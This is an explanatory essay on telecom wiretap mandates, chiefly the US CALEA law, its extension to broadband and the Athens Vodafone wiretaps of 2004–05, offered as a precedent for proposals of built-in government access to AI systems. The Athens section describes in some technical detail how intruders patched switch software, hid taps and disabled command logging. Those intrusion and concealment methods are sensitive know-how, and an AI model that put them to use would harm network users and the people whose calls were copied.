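# Mandated wiretap access in phone networks as a precedent for built-in government access to AI

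## How lawful interception works and what it is taken to show

Lawful interception means copying a named person's communications, or data about those communications, to a government agency under a court order or other legal authority. For most of the telephone's history, this involved clipping wires to a line. Since the 1990s, many governments have passed intercept mandates, which are laws that require carriers (companies that provide telephone or internet connections) to build interception into their networks and keep it working. The US mandate is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA).

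An intercept mandate creates an access point, a built-in function that lets someone other than the user or owner read data from a system or control it. Access points are now being proposed for AI chips, cloud data centres and the services that AI companies sell. Phone networks have had them for three decades, so they are the obvious place to look for evidence of who ends up using access that the law requires. Critics of mandates point above all to the Athens wiretaps of 2004–05 and to Salt Typhoon, the Chinese breach of US carriers found in 2024. How much such episodes prove depends on how an intercept works and which part of it the intruder reached.

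### One intercept, from order to archive

Suppose a judge authorises the police to tap a suspect's phone for thirty days. Details vary by country, but the stages are much the same everywhere. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004) describes nearly all of these stages. Baker, Foster and Sharp worked for Cisco, a maker of network equipment, and wanted one design that would satisfy wiretap laws in many countries.

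The police begin by sending the wiretap order to the carrier. Anyone who reads it on the way learns whom the police are watching. A person who can forge an order can have the carrier's own staff set up a tap.

Authorised staff at the carrier then enter the order into an administration system, usually by hand. They specify the target, the duration and the type of intercept, and often have to translate the name or number on the order into an identifier that the network equipment recognises. The system stores the entry as a target record, which shows who is under surveillance. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) reports that in mobile networks, the carrier's main subscriber database also contains a sign of the order. That database covers hundreds of thousands of customers, and when a target roams onto another company's network, that company learns of the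 order from it. An intruder who can read these systems gets a list of the people under surveillance, and one who can also write to them can add or remove names.

The switches and routers that direct calls and data through the network also make the copies. The switch or router receives an instruction with three main parts: a filter that picks out the target's traffic, an address to send the copies to, and a time limit, so that a fault does not leave the tap running after the order expires. Many early digital exchanges made the copies with their conference-call function, by adding a silent extra party to the call. Anyone who can issue the instruction can choose any customer on that switch and any destination for the copies.

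Secrecy shapes this stage more than any other. Baker and colleagues assumed that the target could trace the route of data packets and notice odd signals or a drop in quality. They therefore placed the tap on equipment that the traffic passes through anyway, usually at the edge of the carrier's network, where copying changes nothing that the customer can see. The customer can't see an unlawful tap through the same function either. Anyone hoping to detect one has to rely on the carrier's controls and logs.

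The copies travel from the switch to a mediation device, a server that collects them and puts them into the format the country's agencies use. If several agencies are tapping the same person, the device makes a copy for each, and no agency needs to know about the others. An intruder in this server can access many live intercepts at once, and the server also sends the copying instructions to the switches. Baker and colleagues call the mediation device "a prime target for attacks" and warn of impostors posing as one. Some carriers, mainly small and medium ones, hire an outside firm to do this work. Landau notes that such firms sit between carriers and many different agencies, so one break-in could expose the intercepts of several carriers.

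The carrier then sends the police what the suspect says over one link and data about the calls over another. US carriers originally used leased private lines. Later rules allowed delivery over the internet, which is harder to secure, and an eavesdropper on an unprotected link can hear the same calls as the police.

The agency stores the intercepted material with its case files, where it can remain for years after the thirty-day order expires. A thief who breaks into this archive gets old intercepts as well as current ones, and an officer with a login can search it for reasons that no judge approved.

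### Call content and call data

The two delivery links reflect a legal distinction between call content, which is what someone says or writes, and call data, which is who contacted whom, when and from where. Many orders cover only the data. A pen register collects it for outgoing calls and a trap-and-trace for incoming ones. A carrier therefore needs equipment that can hand over the data without the content.

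The legal distinction between content and call data is not always clear in practice. Landau gives the example of digits that a caller presses after the call has connected. A prescription number entered for a pharmacy is content, while a phone number entered for a long-distance service is call data, but both travel on the channel that carries the voice.

Call data has less legal protection than the content of calls, but it can be very revealing in bulk because it shows whom a journalist or an official talks to. Encryption also tends to leave it exposed. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the receiver can read a message, so a carrier that never held the keys cannot give them to the police or lose them to a spy. The carrier can usually still see who is in touch with whom.

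### Who operates the tap

In the Cisco design, the carrier handles every step between the order and the delivery. The agency uses only three of the system's eight connections, one to submit the order and two to receive the results, and it cannot start a tap by itself. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, Levy and Robinson (2018), who were both technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argue that any future scheme for encrypted services should keep that feature. They want a person at the company to take part in carrying out every request, because this limits how many requests anyone can make.

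Other countries let the agency connect directly. Its officers choose targets from their own terminal, and the carrier may never learn who the targets are. Russia's SORM system is the best-known example. One security argument for direct connection is that the carrier's employees and computers hold no list of targets to leak. However, nobody outside the agency can ask for the court order.

Automation has blurred the contrast. Blaze, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told a congressional committee in April 2025 that wiretaps used to involve a human in the loop and no longer do (The Washington Times, 2025). Landau argues that intruders can hack a system more easily than they can find a phone company insider and "hack" that person. A carrier may formally be in charge, but if its software acts on any well-formed instruction, that does little to stop someone who has stolen the right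 password.

### The argument from precedent

Security researchers have drawn a general lesson from these facts and apply it to each new proposal for built-in access. Their argument has the following steps.

1. A mandate puts much the same access point into every network it covers, hidden from users and operable from a distance. Carriers build to shared standards, so what an intruder learns on one network is useful on the next. Blaze's written testimony, which Muffett quotes, describes wiretap interfaces in every switch as "effectively an open invitation to foreign adversaries". The vast majority of the customers behind those switches will never be under investigation.

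2. The access point concentrates value. A foreign intelligence service with a carrier's target records can check them for its own agents, and learn which ones the host country has found and which it has missed. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Keys under doormats*, a 2015 paper by fifteen computer security specialists, compare the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which numerous federal agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on one vulnerable institution.

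3. It outlasts the conditions and the officials it was designed for. The authors of CALEA had in mind the organised criminals and drug dealers of the 1990s, Landau writes, and gave little thought to state hackers. Blaze's testimony, as quoted by Schneier, in *Arguing Against CALEA*, adds that the legal requirements have changed little in three decades while the networks have changed radically. Officials who promise restraint also leave office, and their successors inherit the capability.

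4. So others will come to use it. The function responds to whoever holds the right credentials. As Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, puts it, the technical capability "cannot differentiate between good guys and bad guys".

Citizen Lab's *(Un)forced Errors*, a 2026 submission to Canada's House of Commons by a University of Toronto research group, cites a leaked US National Security Agency document that describes how the agency targets and exploits the interception capabilities other countries have imposed on their networks. A government that does this has good reason to expect other governments to do the same to it.

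The conclusion is still a forecast, and its advocates know it. Landau (2025), in *Foreign Influence on Americans’ Data Through the CLOUD Act*, congressional testimony about a British demand for access to Apple users' data, calls lawful access "an architected security breach". But she concedes that the link between built-in access and weaker security is not a mathematical theorem. The argument is that interception makes complicated systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. That is a sound engineering rule, but it does not establish how often intruders will breach intercept systems. The known cases cannot be used to calculate the odds either, because nobody has a count of the systems that intruders have never entered, and intruders who succeed try to stay unnoticed.

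### The case for requiring access

Defenders of mandates point out that intruders break into networks whether or not a law requires wiretaps. Levy and Robinson object to treating security as all or nothing. Users already trust a provider to write decent code, to guard the keys that mark its software updates as genuine, and to keep intruders out of its development network. A failure at any of these can expose everyone. They would judge an access scheme by whether it makes such harm more likely or an attacker's work easier. They accept that some designs fail this test, and call a global key held by governments "catastrophically dumb".

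Levy and Robinson also insist that courts need some means of access, because a judge's order for a tap is useless if no company can carry it out. The usual alternative is lawful hacking, in which the police break into the suspect's device through a flaw in its software. They reply that this requires governments to keep a stock of flaws they have not reported for repair, and that criminals can find and buy the same flaws. Their argument has since weakened somewhat. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said on a Lawfare podcast that lawful hacking had proved more robust than he once thought, and that the breach of CALEA systems was a vivid reminder of the worst case.

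A bolder claim, made about Canada's Bill C-22, is that a mandate can improve security. The bill would let the government require communications providers to build interception capabilities, and it was still before a Senate committee on 7 November 2026. Public Safety Canada wrote *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026) to prepare the responsible minister for questions about the bill. According to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), a digest by the news site anoni.net, the notes relay an assessment by Canada's signals intelligence agency that the bill would replace ad hoc, voluntary arrangements with standardised, managed ones. The bill also excuses a provider from any requirement it cannot meet without creating a "systemic vulnerability", a weakness that affects many users and not just the target. Citizen Lab considers these safeguards ill-defined.

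The claim that standardised wiretap arrangements improve security deserves more attention than critics usually give it. Agencies wiretapped phones before any mandate existed, and improvised taps can be badly secured too. But standardisation also lets an intruder use what they learn at one carrier against others, so the benefit depends on whether anyone tests and maintains the standard equipment.

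The two camps are closer on the facts than their language suggests. Landau quotes Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that governments would back end-to-end encryption without reservation if security were their only aim. On the other side, a witness critical of C-22 told a Canadian House of Commons committee in May 2026 that the bill certainly creates new risks, and that the question is whether it mitigates them adequately. The camps still disagree about how large the risk is and how much of it good design can remove.

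### Capture and the counterfactual test

Capture is the use of an access point by someone the law did not authorise, or for a purpose it did not intend. Foreign capture is capture by another state, which normally has to break in or recruit an insider. Domestic capture is capture by the home state's own agencies, which may already hold valid credentials. Encryption and better passwords help against foreign capture. They do almost nothing to stop an officer who misuses authorised access, so protection against that has to come from judges, audits and carrier staff who can refuse.

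The counterfactual test is whether the same harm would have occurred without the required access point. Intruders can reach a wiretap system without the wiretap law having caused the damage. Carriers keep call records for billing, for example, so a spy inside the network could steal those whatever the law required. But a mandate can add to the harm even if the intruders got in another way. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports an FBI official's statement that the wiretap systems were not necessarily Salt Typhoon's first point of entry, but this leaves open what the intruders gained from those systems once they were inside.

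Wiretaps would still exist without a mandate, and the test has to account for them. In the 1980s, US phone companies already kept databases of their taps at a few work centres in each city, and a hacker got into some of these databases. The test should therefore compare a built-in, automated and more centralised system with the scattered, partly manual one that courts would otherwise have used. For domestic capture, the comparison should be with what an agency could have obtained by asking, since carriers have often cooperated without a law requiring them to build the capability.

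## The US law that required wiretap capability in phone networks

Until the 1980s, US police could tap most phones without a law governing how phone companies built their networks. A pair of copper wires connected each customer to a local exchange, and an officer with a court order could attach a tap to the wires with little help from the phone company. The police resolved technical problems privately with the local phone monopoly. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report that accompanied the CALEA bill, gives this account and explains why the arrangement stopped working.

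The law already required phone companies to help with wiretaps. One company had refused to assist the FBI, and a federal appeals court sided with the company in 1970. Congress then let judges order whatever assistance a wiretap needed. But no court had decided whether companies also had to design their networks so that wiretaps would work.

New services made that question urgent. A tap on a suspect's line misses forwarded calls, because the exchange sends them to another number before they reach the line. It also misses the full number when the suspect uses speed dialling, because the suspect presses only a key or two and the exchange looks up the rest. A mobile phone has no wires to tap, so the police have to use the mobile company's switch, and early mobile switches could run only a limited number of taps at once. Digital transmission merged many calls into one signal on an optical fibre,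 and the FBI doubted that it could extract a single call. After the Bell phone monopoly was broken up in 1984, the FBI also had to solve each problem with many companies instead of one.

### Why the 1992 proposal failed

The FBI asked Congress for a design mandate in 1992. Its draft bill covered every provider of electronic communications and every operator of a private switchboard. They would have had three years to make their systems tappable, and those that missed the deadline would have faced fines of $10,000 a day. The attorney general could have granted exemptions, but the draft gave no criteria for them.

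Senator Patrick Leahy chaired the subcommittee that handled the draft. His Senate statement, *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (Leahy, 1992), included an analysis by a coalition of phone companies, computer companies and civil liberties groups. The coalition accepted that the FBI was entitled to full cooperation with its wiretaps, but objected that the draft would cover office computer networks, online services such as Prodigy, and bulletin boards that hobbyists ran from home. The draft also left companies and their customers to pay, although the General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, had found that nobody had systematically worked out the alternatives or their costs.

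The coalition doubted the need for the mandate as well. Courts had authorised 856 wiretaps in 1991, in a country with more than 138 million phone lines. The coalition argued that it would be cheaper to pay for equipment only on the lines that the police tapped. It also warned that mandatory "back doors" might "become known to and be exploited by criminals".

Leahy promised to keep working with the FBI but refused to force businesses to make their computer systems vulnerable. Congress did not pass a wiretap capability law that session.

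### What changed by 1994

Louis Freeh, who became FBI director in 1993, made the bill one of his top priorities. According to university course notes (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005), his personal lobbying won the support that earlier versions had lacked. In March 1994 he told Congress that the FBI could soon be "out of the wiretap business", according to a Reuters story that Ferguson (1994) posted to a mailing list.

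In the Reuters story, Freeh also says that the police had abandoned 91 court-approved wiretaps the year before. The House Judiciary Committee described these more cautiously, as 91 incidents in which technical obstacles kept agencies from fully carrying out surveillance, including pen registers. Some people still doubted that a problem existed, so the FBI asked police forces again and reported 183 cases in April. In 54 of them, a mobile switch had too few ports for the taps the police wanted. In 33, the police could not capture the dialled digits at the same time as the sound. Speed dialling, voice dialling and call waiting accounted for 20, voice mail for 12 and call forwarding for 10. The FBI gave Congress the details in confidence, so outsiders could not check them.

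The list partly supported both sides. The 1992 coalition had said that limited capacity caused the few real problems, and capacity was the largest single category. But the coalition had also said that equipment design caused none, and it plainly caused many of the other cases.

Other witnesses moved closer to the FBI's position. The GAO, which had complained in 1992 that the FBI had not defined its needs, testified in August 1994 that the obstacles were real and that the FBI had made progress. Roy Neel, who represented the phone companies, conceded that in a number of cases the police would probably lose much of their ability to wiretap because of new services.

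Leahy and Representative Don Edwards introduced a much narrower bill that August. It applied only to carriers and let the industry write the technical standards. The original FBI version would have banned services that the police could not tap, but the new bill allowed such a service if the carrier had no reasonable way to make it tappable. The sponsors also added privacy protections. Police would need a court order, no longer just a subpoena, to learn whom someone was emailing.

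The bill also authorised $500 million, mainly to retrofit existing equipment. Who would pay after that was still in dispute in September, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the question, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 1994), a digital rights group. Congress passed the bill on 7 October, and it became law on 25 October 1994.

### What carriers must be able to do

CALEA gave the police no new power to wiretap. That power comes from a 1968 law on criminal investigations and a 1978 law on foreign intelligence. In section 103 of the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), the U.S. Congress instead required carriers to be able to do four things whenever an agency presents a court order or other lawful authorisation:

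1. Isolate everything that a particular subscriber sends or receives, leaving out other people's communications, and let the government intercept it as it happens.
2. Isolate the subscriber's call data, if it is reasonably available, and match it to the right call. If the agency has only a pen register or trap-and-trace order, this must not reveal the subscriber's location beyond what the phone number shows.
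3. Deliver both to a place away from the carrier's premises, in a format that the government's own lines or equipment can carry.
4. Do this unobtrusively, while protecting the communications that the order does not cover and information about the government's interceptions.

The last duty covers records of wiretap targets, so Congress made carriers responsible in 1994 for protecting lists that foreign spies would later want. It set no standard for how well carriers had to protect them.

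Section 104 requires the attorney general to publish how many wiretaps carriers in each area must be able to run at the same time.

Agencies may not ban new features or dictate how a carrier meets these duties. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Anyone who finds a standard deficient, including a privacy group, can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to replace it. The committee wanted everyone involved to read the requirements narrowly, as "both a floor and a ceiling".

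This safe harbour made the law easier for carriers to accept, but it also lets them leave out any security protection that the industry standard leaves out and still comply. Testers later found flaws in switches that met the standard.

### What Congress left out

The four duties do not apply to "information services", which Congress defined broadly as services that let people create, store, process, retrieve or otherwise use information "via telecommunications". That wording now affects whether CALEA could cover chatbots. In 1994 the committee had in mind email and online services, and it named CompuServe, Prodigy, America Online and "Internet service providers". Police could still get an order to tap these services, and the owners had to help, but the owners did not have to build anything in advance. Congress also excluded private networks, such as those that connect cash machines.

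Congress also required a carrier to decrypt a customer's communications only if the carrier had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. The committee added that carriers remained free to offer encryption they could not undo. This was a considerable concession, because a carrier could carry out a wiretap correctly and still deliver communications that the police could not read.

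### Who switches on the tap

Under Section 105, a tap inside a carrier's switching premises can start only under a court order or other lawful authorisation, and "with the affirmative intervention of an individual officer or employee of the carrier". According to the committee, the police therefore cannot switch on a tap remotely, and cannot enter a switching office to install one without the carrier's knowledge and consent. Congress thus rejected the kind of direct connection that Russia's security services have.

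The committee's draft had required only the employee's involvement. The final text also requires lawful authorisation and makes the employee follow FCC regulations. That is an improvement, since under the draft an employee acting alone could have met the section's terms.

The section still has gaps. It covers only switching premises, and the committee accepted that government staff could tap local wires themselves. Congress also never defined "affirmative intervention". The committee evidently pictured a technician who receives an order and acts on it. Blaze told Congress in 2025 that wiretaps no longer involve a human in the loop. If he was right, current practice is very different from what the committee pictured.

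Congress left the details to the FCC in section 301, under the heading "Compliance cost recovery". In the Act as Congress passed it, this section tells the FCC to write rules that make carriers do the following:

- supervise their officers and employees, so that nobody activates a tap or obtains call data without proper authorisation
- keep secure and accurate records of every interception, whether or not anyone authorised it
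- submit their policies to the FCC, which must review them and order changes where they fall short

If an employee breaks one of these policies, the carrier is liable. Congress clearly expected that someone might misuse the taps and wanted a record if they did, but it expected that person to be a carrier employee. Section 105 has no explicit rule about an intruder who reaches the wiretap system over a network, and whether it obliges carriers to keep such intruders out was still unsettled when the FCC ruled on the question in 2025.

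### Who paid

Who paid for wiretap capability depended on the age of the equipment. The Justice Department could pay the reasonable cost of retrofitting equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If it chose not to, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers had to pay to make newer equipment compliant, unless the FCC found that compliance was not reasonably achievable. In that case, the government could pay the extra cost or accept the equipment without the capability. The government also had to pay for any capacity it wanted carriers to add for more simultaneous taps.

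The committee's draft authorised $500 million for 1995 to 1997 and any further sums needed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the further sums would come to about $100 million a year in 1998 and 1999, but warned that this figure was very uncertain because nobody knew what the technical solutions would be. The final Act dropped the open-ended funding and authorised a total of $500 million through 1998.

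Congress approved the funding only in 1996, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. An amendment that year created a special fund for the payments and allowed any federal agency with law enforcement or intelligence responsibilities to put unspent money into it.

Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers comply with CALEA in the first years. That figure is often quoted as the law's price, but it leaves out most later equipment, which carriers paid for. Section 301 let them ask the FCC for permission to recover the money through their charges. Phone customers therefore paid part of the cost, and that part never appeared in the federal budget.

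### From telephones to the internet

While the bill was before Congress in 1994, Senator Larry Pressler asked Freeh whether the FBI was after strictly what people say over a telephone. Freeh said that was his understanding. He also testified that the law would give the police no more and no less access than before. When the bill passed, the EFF (1994) told its supporters that the design rules did not apply to online services such as the internet.

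But Congress evidently expected that something would one day replace the telephone. The Act's "substantial replacement" clause lets the FCC treat a company as a carrier if its switching or transmission service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service" and covering it is in the public interest.

Ten years later the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked the FCC to use its powers. They complained that providers without intercept capabilities were already compromising surveillance, according to *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruling that settled the matter. After receiving thousands of pages of comments from more than 40 parties, the FCC largely agreed in 2005 and extended CALEA to broadband internet access and to internet calling services that connect with the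 ordinary phone network.

CALEA excludes information services, so the FCC had to explain how the law could still cover broadband. It reasoned that some services both transmit data and store or process it, and that CALEA applies only to the transmission. A broadband company would have to make its connections tappable, but not its email storage or the websites it hosted.

The FCC also had to show that broadband replaced a substantial portion of phone service. In 1994 most people reached the internet by dialing in over their phone line with a modem, and the FCC held that replacing this use of the phone was enough. The committee had described the test differently in 1994, as whether a service had replaced the local phone for a substantial portion of the public in a state. Far fewer broadband services would have passed that test in 2005, when many broadband customers still kept an ordinary phone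 for calls.

A second FCC order in 2006 set compliance deadlines for both kinds of provider, the law firm K&L Gates told its clients.

### How the court decided

The American Council on Education's *Brief for Petitioners* (2006) lists university and library associations, the American Civil Liberties Union and the computer maker Sun Microsystems among the petitioners. Verizon, which already had to comply as a phone company, joined the case on the FCC's side.

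The court upheld the FCC's order on 9 June 2006 by two votes to one. Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which a court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. If the statute was ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the responsible agency, even if the judges would have preferred another. The majority did not hold that the FCC's reading of CALEA was the best one.

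The petitioners mainly argued that broadband was an information service and therefore exempt from CALEA. The FCC had already classified it that way under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the Supreme Court had upheld that decision, and CALEA defines "information service" in almost the same words.

The majority replied that the Supreme Court had only found the FCC's reading of the 1996 law reasonable and had not held that broadband contains no telecommunications at all. CALEA also differs from the 1996 law in ways that made another reading reasonable. It has the substantial replacement clause, which the 1996 law lacks. It exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, which suggests that one company, or even one service, can be partly covered. Its purpose is to help law enforcement, while the 1996 law was meant to promote deregulation and competition.

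The majority briefly rejected the other two arguments. The petitioners said the FCC had refused to classify internet calling, but the majority found that it had done so, and the petitioners' lawyer told the court that they were not disputing which category it belonged in. The petitioners also feared that the order would extend deep into university networks. The majority answered that the order expressly exempted private networks and that the petitioners could sue if the FCC ever went further.

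Judge Harry Edwards dissented. He argued that an information service is defined as one that offers information "via telecommunications", so every exempt service includes some telecommunications. If the FCC could regulate that part separately, the exemption would protect no service. Edwards called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". He accepted that the FCC might be right about what the police needed, but said it had to ask Congress for a new law.

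Edwards did not object to covering internet calling, which does the same job as a telephone. He gave it as an example of what the substantial replacement clause was for. All three judges therefore accepted that CALEA could cover phone calls made over the internet, but they split over whether it could also cover everything else carried on a broadband line.

I find Edwards's reading of the definition hard to answer on the words alone.

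The phrase "insofar as" gives the majority some support, but its decision depended heavily on deference to the FCC. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 but left in force earlier rulings that relied on it. A regulator trying a similar extension today would have to persuade a court that its reading of the law was the best one, although the replacement clause's explicit grant of power would still help.

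Leahy, known as CALEA's main sponsor, sided with the dissent. He said the ruling stretched a law for "the telephone system of 1994 to cover the Internet of 2006" (Yost 2006). The challengers asked the full court to reconsider, arguing in their *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had explicitly exempted internet access, but the ruling stood.

### How many wiretaps the law serves

US courts authorised 1,773 wiretaps in 2005, the year the FCC extended CALEA to broadband, according to *2005 Wiretap Report* (Hibbitts, 2006). The number rose to 4,148 in 2015, then fell by 58 per cent to 1,735 in 2025, close to its 2005 level. The 2025 total comprised 873 federal and 862 state wiretaps, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

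Much of the drop from 2,297 in 2024 came from the DEA, which reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 and 416 in 2025. The agency said it had cleared an old backlog in 2024. Drugs were the most serious offence in 51 per cent of all applications in 2025.

These figures understate how often agencies use CALEA's capabilities. The office's summary, *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026), states that the figures exclude foreign intelligence wiretaps and most pen registers. Pen registers were already more common than wiretaps in 1991, when federal agencies alone obtained 2,445 orders for them, compared with 856 wiretaps by federal and state authorities combined. The figures do, however, include hidden microphones, which do not need a carrier's help.

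In 2025, officials encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Those 486 made up 28 per cent of all the wiretaps that courts authorised that year.

### Law enforcement's case

The case for CALEA starts from Congress's 1968 decision to let judges authorize police to listen to a suspect's calls when investigating certain serious crimes. Without a design mandate, a phone company's choice of switch can make a judge's order impossible to carry out, even if the company doesn't intend to obstruct police. A suspect could escape surveillance just by signing up for call forwarding.

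Voluntary cooperation was unlikely to fix this. The phone companies and the FBI had set up a joint committee to look for solutions, but no company had to join it or carry out its recommendations. A company that spent money on wiretap capability would also have been at a disadvantage against rivals that did not. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning argued for legislation in an essay that the PRIVACY Forum (1994) mailing list published days before the vote.

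Police cannot know in advance which line a kidnapper or drug trafficker will use, so if only some switches have wiretap capability, it will often be missing when they need it. The small number of wiretaps therefore does not show that the capability is unnecessary. The wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of that year, an average of more than three per wiretap.

There is also a civil liberties argument for the mandate. The House committee pointed out that the old private deals between the police and phone monopolies were made without public knowledge or oversight. CALEA put the requirements in a public statute, let privacy groups challenge the standards, and required a carrier employee to take part in wiretaps.

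The weakest part of the case for the law is the claim that it changed nothing. Freeh repeated this claim in a letter after the law passed, writing that CALEA "merely maintains the status quo" (Freeh (1995)). That is a fair description of what the police could hear, but companies had never before had a legal duty to design their networks for wiretapping, as the 1992 coalition pointed out, and that design creates the security risk. The arrest figures are also inconclusive, since they do not show how many of those cases the police could have solved in other ways.

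### Legal updating or capture

Congress foresaw that new services would replace the telephone, that customers would encrypt their calls, and that a carrier's employees might abuse the taps, and it wrote a provision for each. It let the FCC decide which services counted as replacements and how carriers should supervise their staff, and it let the industry decide how the equipment would work.

After the law was extended to broadband, the same agencies used the access points for the same purpose and still needed the same court orders. They had requested the extension publicly, and a court reviewed the result, so the extension was not capture. For internet calling, it was an ordinary legal update of the kind the replacement clause provided for.

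The House committee had listed internet service providers among the companies that CALEA did not cover, and FBI director Freeh had told a senator that the law was about telephones. Eleven years later, a regulator extended the law to broadband at the request of the agencies that wanted the access, without a new vote in Congress. Freeh's assurance had no legal force, and only part of the written exclusion survived. The extension did not change the law's limit on decryption.

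Extending the requirement to broadband also increased the harm an intruder could do by gaining access to the wiretap system. In 1994, a tap on a phone line would have exposed a person's calls and perhaps a slow modem connection, while a tap on a broadband line can expose everything a household sends and receives over the internet, except what encryption protects.

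## The Athens wiretaps of 2004–05

For seven months in 2004 and 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of the Greek prime minister and about a hundred other people through the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier. The intruders used a wiretap function that Ericsson, the Swedish manufacturer of the switches, had included in a software upgrade. Greece had no rules in force for such wiretaps, and Vodafone had never used the function.

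*The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, is the fullest technical account of the wiretaps. They worked from interviews, technical documents and hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. They could explain how the intruders tapped the phones but not who the intruders were.

### Half of a wiretap system

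Lawful interception on Ericsson's AXE switches requires two pieces of software. The remote-control equipment subsystem (RES) runs inside the switch and copies the calls. The carrier's staff use the interception management system (IMS) to enter court orders and start taps.

The IMS keeps a list of the taps that staff have requested, and the RES keeps a list of the taps that are running. A running tap with no matching request was probably started illegally, and an audit that compares the two lists will find it.

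Vodafone had the RES but not the IMS, which cost extra. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reports that Vodafone had not bought the IMS or the digital key that activates the system, because Greek law did not yet provide for such taps. The RES still arrived as part of an upgrade that Vodafone's technicians installed in early 2003. Ericsson mentioned it in a letter that came with the upgrade, so Vodafone had written notice that its switches could now copy calls.

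Ericsson probably included the intercept function because many countries required it by then, and maintaining one version of the switch's software is easier than removing the function for customers elsewhere.

The Greek government also wanted the capability. The Athens newspaper Kathimerini, which investigated the case with The Intercept, reported in an article reprinted by Neos Kosmos that the US had put heavy pressure on Greece to make mobile networks tappable before the Olympic Games of August 2004. In December 2003 the public order ministry called in the three mobile carriers to discuss how to do it. An election in March 2004 delayed the necessary decree, which took effect on 10 March 2005, six days after Ericsson told Vodafone about the illegal taps.

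### How the rogue software worked

A phone switch has to run for years without a restart, because restarting it would cut off calls, including emergency calls. Ericsson therefore let engineers change the AXE's software while it was running. The release that Vodafone used in 2004 had about 1,760 modules, each with some spare space for corrections. To fix a faulty instruction, an engineer replaced it with one that sent the processor to new code in the spare space.

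The intruders used this repair method to add their own code. Ericsson officials testified that the intruders had patched 29 modules. The patches started taps directly in the switch, using the RES's copying function and bypassing the IMS. Once started, each tap worked like a lawful one, except that the copy went to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators called shadow phones. The software also sent the shadow phones text messages with the location and other details of each call. The intruders could listen live and probably made recordings, though nobody has found any.

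Vodafone's encryption did not protect the targets because it covered only the radio link between a handset and the nearest base station. Calls crossed the core of the network unencrypted, and the intruders needed access to only a few of the central switches.

Once the intruders controlled a switch, copying the calls was fairly simple, and they put much of their ingenuity into hiding it. The full Ericsson system would have entered the tapped numbers in an official register on the switch, but the rogue software kept them in an area of memory that the rest of the system did not use. It also altered the commands that list active modules so that they left out the ones involved in intercepts. Technicians normally check that existing modules are intact before they install an upgrade. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had tampered with this check too, since nobody noticed anything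 wrong.

The intruders had to get back in periodically to change the list of targets. They could do this by typing an ordinary command followed by six spaces, which turned off the switch's log of commands, silenced the alarm that should have gone off when logging stopped, and unlocked the intercept commands. They had also added their own username and password. Security specialists call software that conceals itself this way a rootkit, and Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier one on a phone switch.

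The intruders registered five of the shadow phones in early June 2004 and the other nine on 4 August. Over the following week they installed the software on three exchanges and entered the first target numbers, finishing two days before the Olympics opened on 13 August. In late October they added a fourth exchange, where they seem only to have run tests.

### The targets

The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* reports that 106 customers were tapped. They included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and Greece's European commissioner. Senior staff at several ministries, the navy's general staff and the ruling party were also tapped. The rest included journalists, peace activists, civil rights and anti-globalisation groups, and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy.

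No single motive easily explains that list of targets. Fear of an attack on the Games might explain an interest in radical groups, but not in the defence minister or the prime minister's wife. Some people in Greece suspected that the intruders had tapped the activists only to mislead investigators.

### Discovery and lost evidence

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software on the fourth exchange and accidentally interfered with the forwarding of text messages from another carrier. The exchange automatically reported the failures. Vodafone took them for an ordinary fault and asked Ericsson to investigate.

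AXE switches regularly save a snapshot of all their programs and data. Ericsson's engineers searched the snapshots and found two areas of memory that held phone numbers, and then the programs that used them. They had only machine code, so they reconstructed an approximation of the original program, about 6,500 lines long, and ran it in a simulator. They learned from earlier snapshots when the taps had started, and whom the targets had spoken to, when and for how long.

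Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue software on 4 March. Technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day Vodafone Greece's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. On 9 March the family of Costas Tsalikidis, the company's 38-year-old head of network planning, found him hanged in his apartment. Koronias informed the prime minister's office and the minister of public order on 10 March. He did not go directly to the police or to the communications privacy regulator, ADAE. The public learned of the taps only in February 2006, when three ministers held a press conference.

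When Vodafone removed the software, the police probably lost their best chance of an arrest. While the taps were running, the police could have located the shadow phones from their radio signals. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal almost certainly alerted the intruders. But their timeline shows that the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March, three days before anyone at Vodafone touched the software. Someone may have warned the intruders as soon as Ericsson reported its findings, or the intruders may have had no calls to make in those few days.

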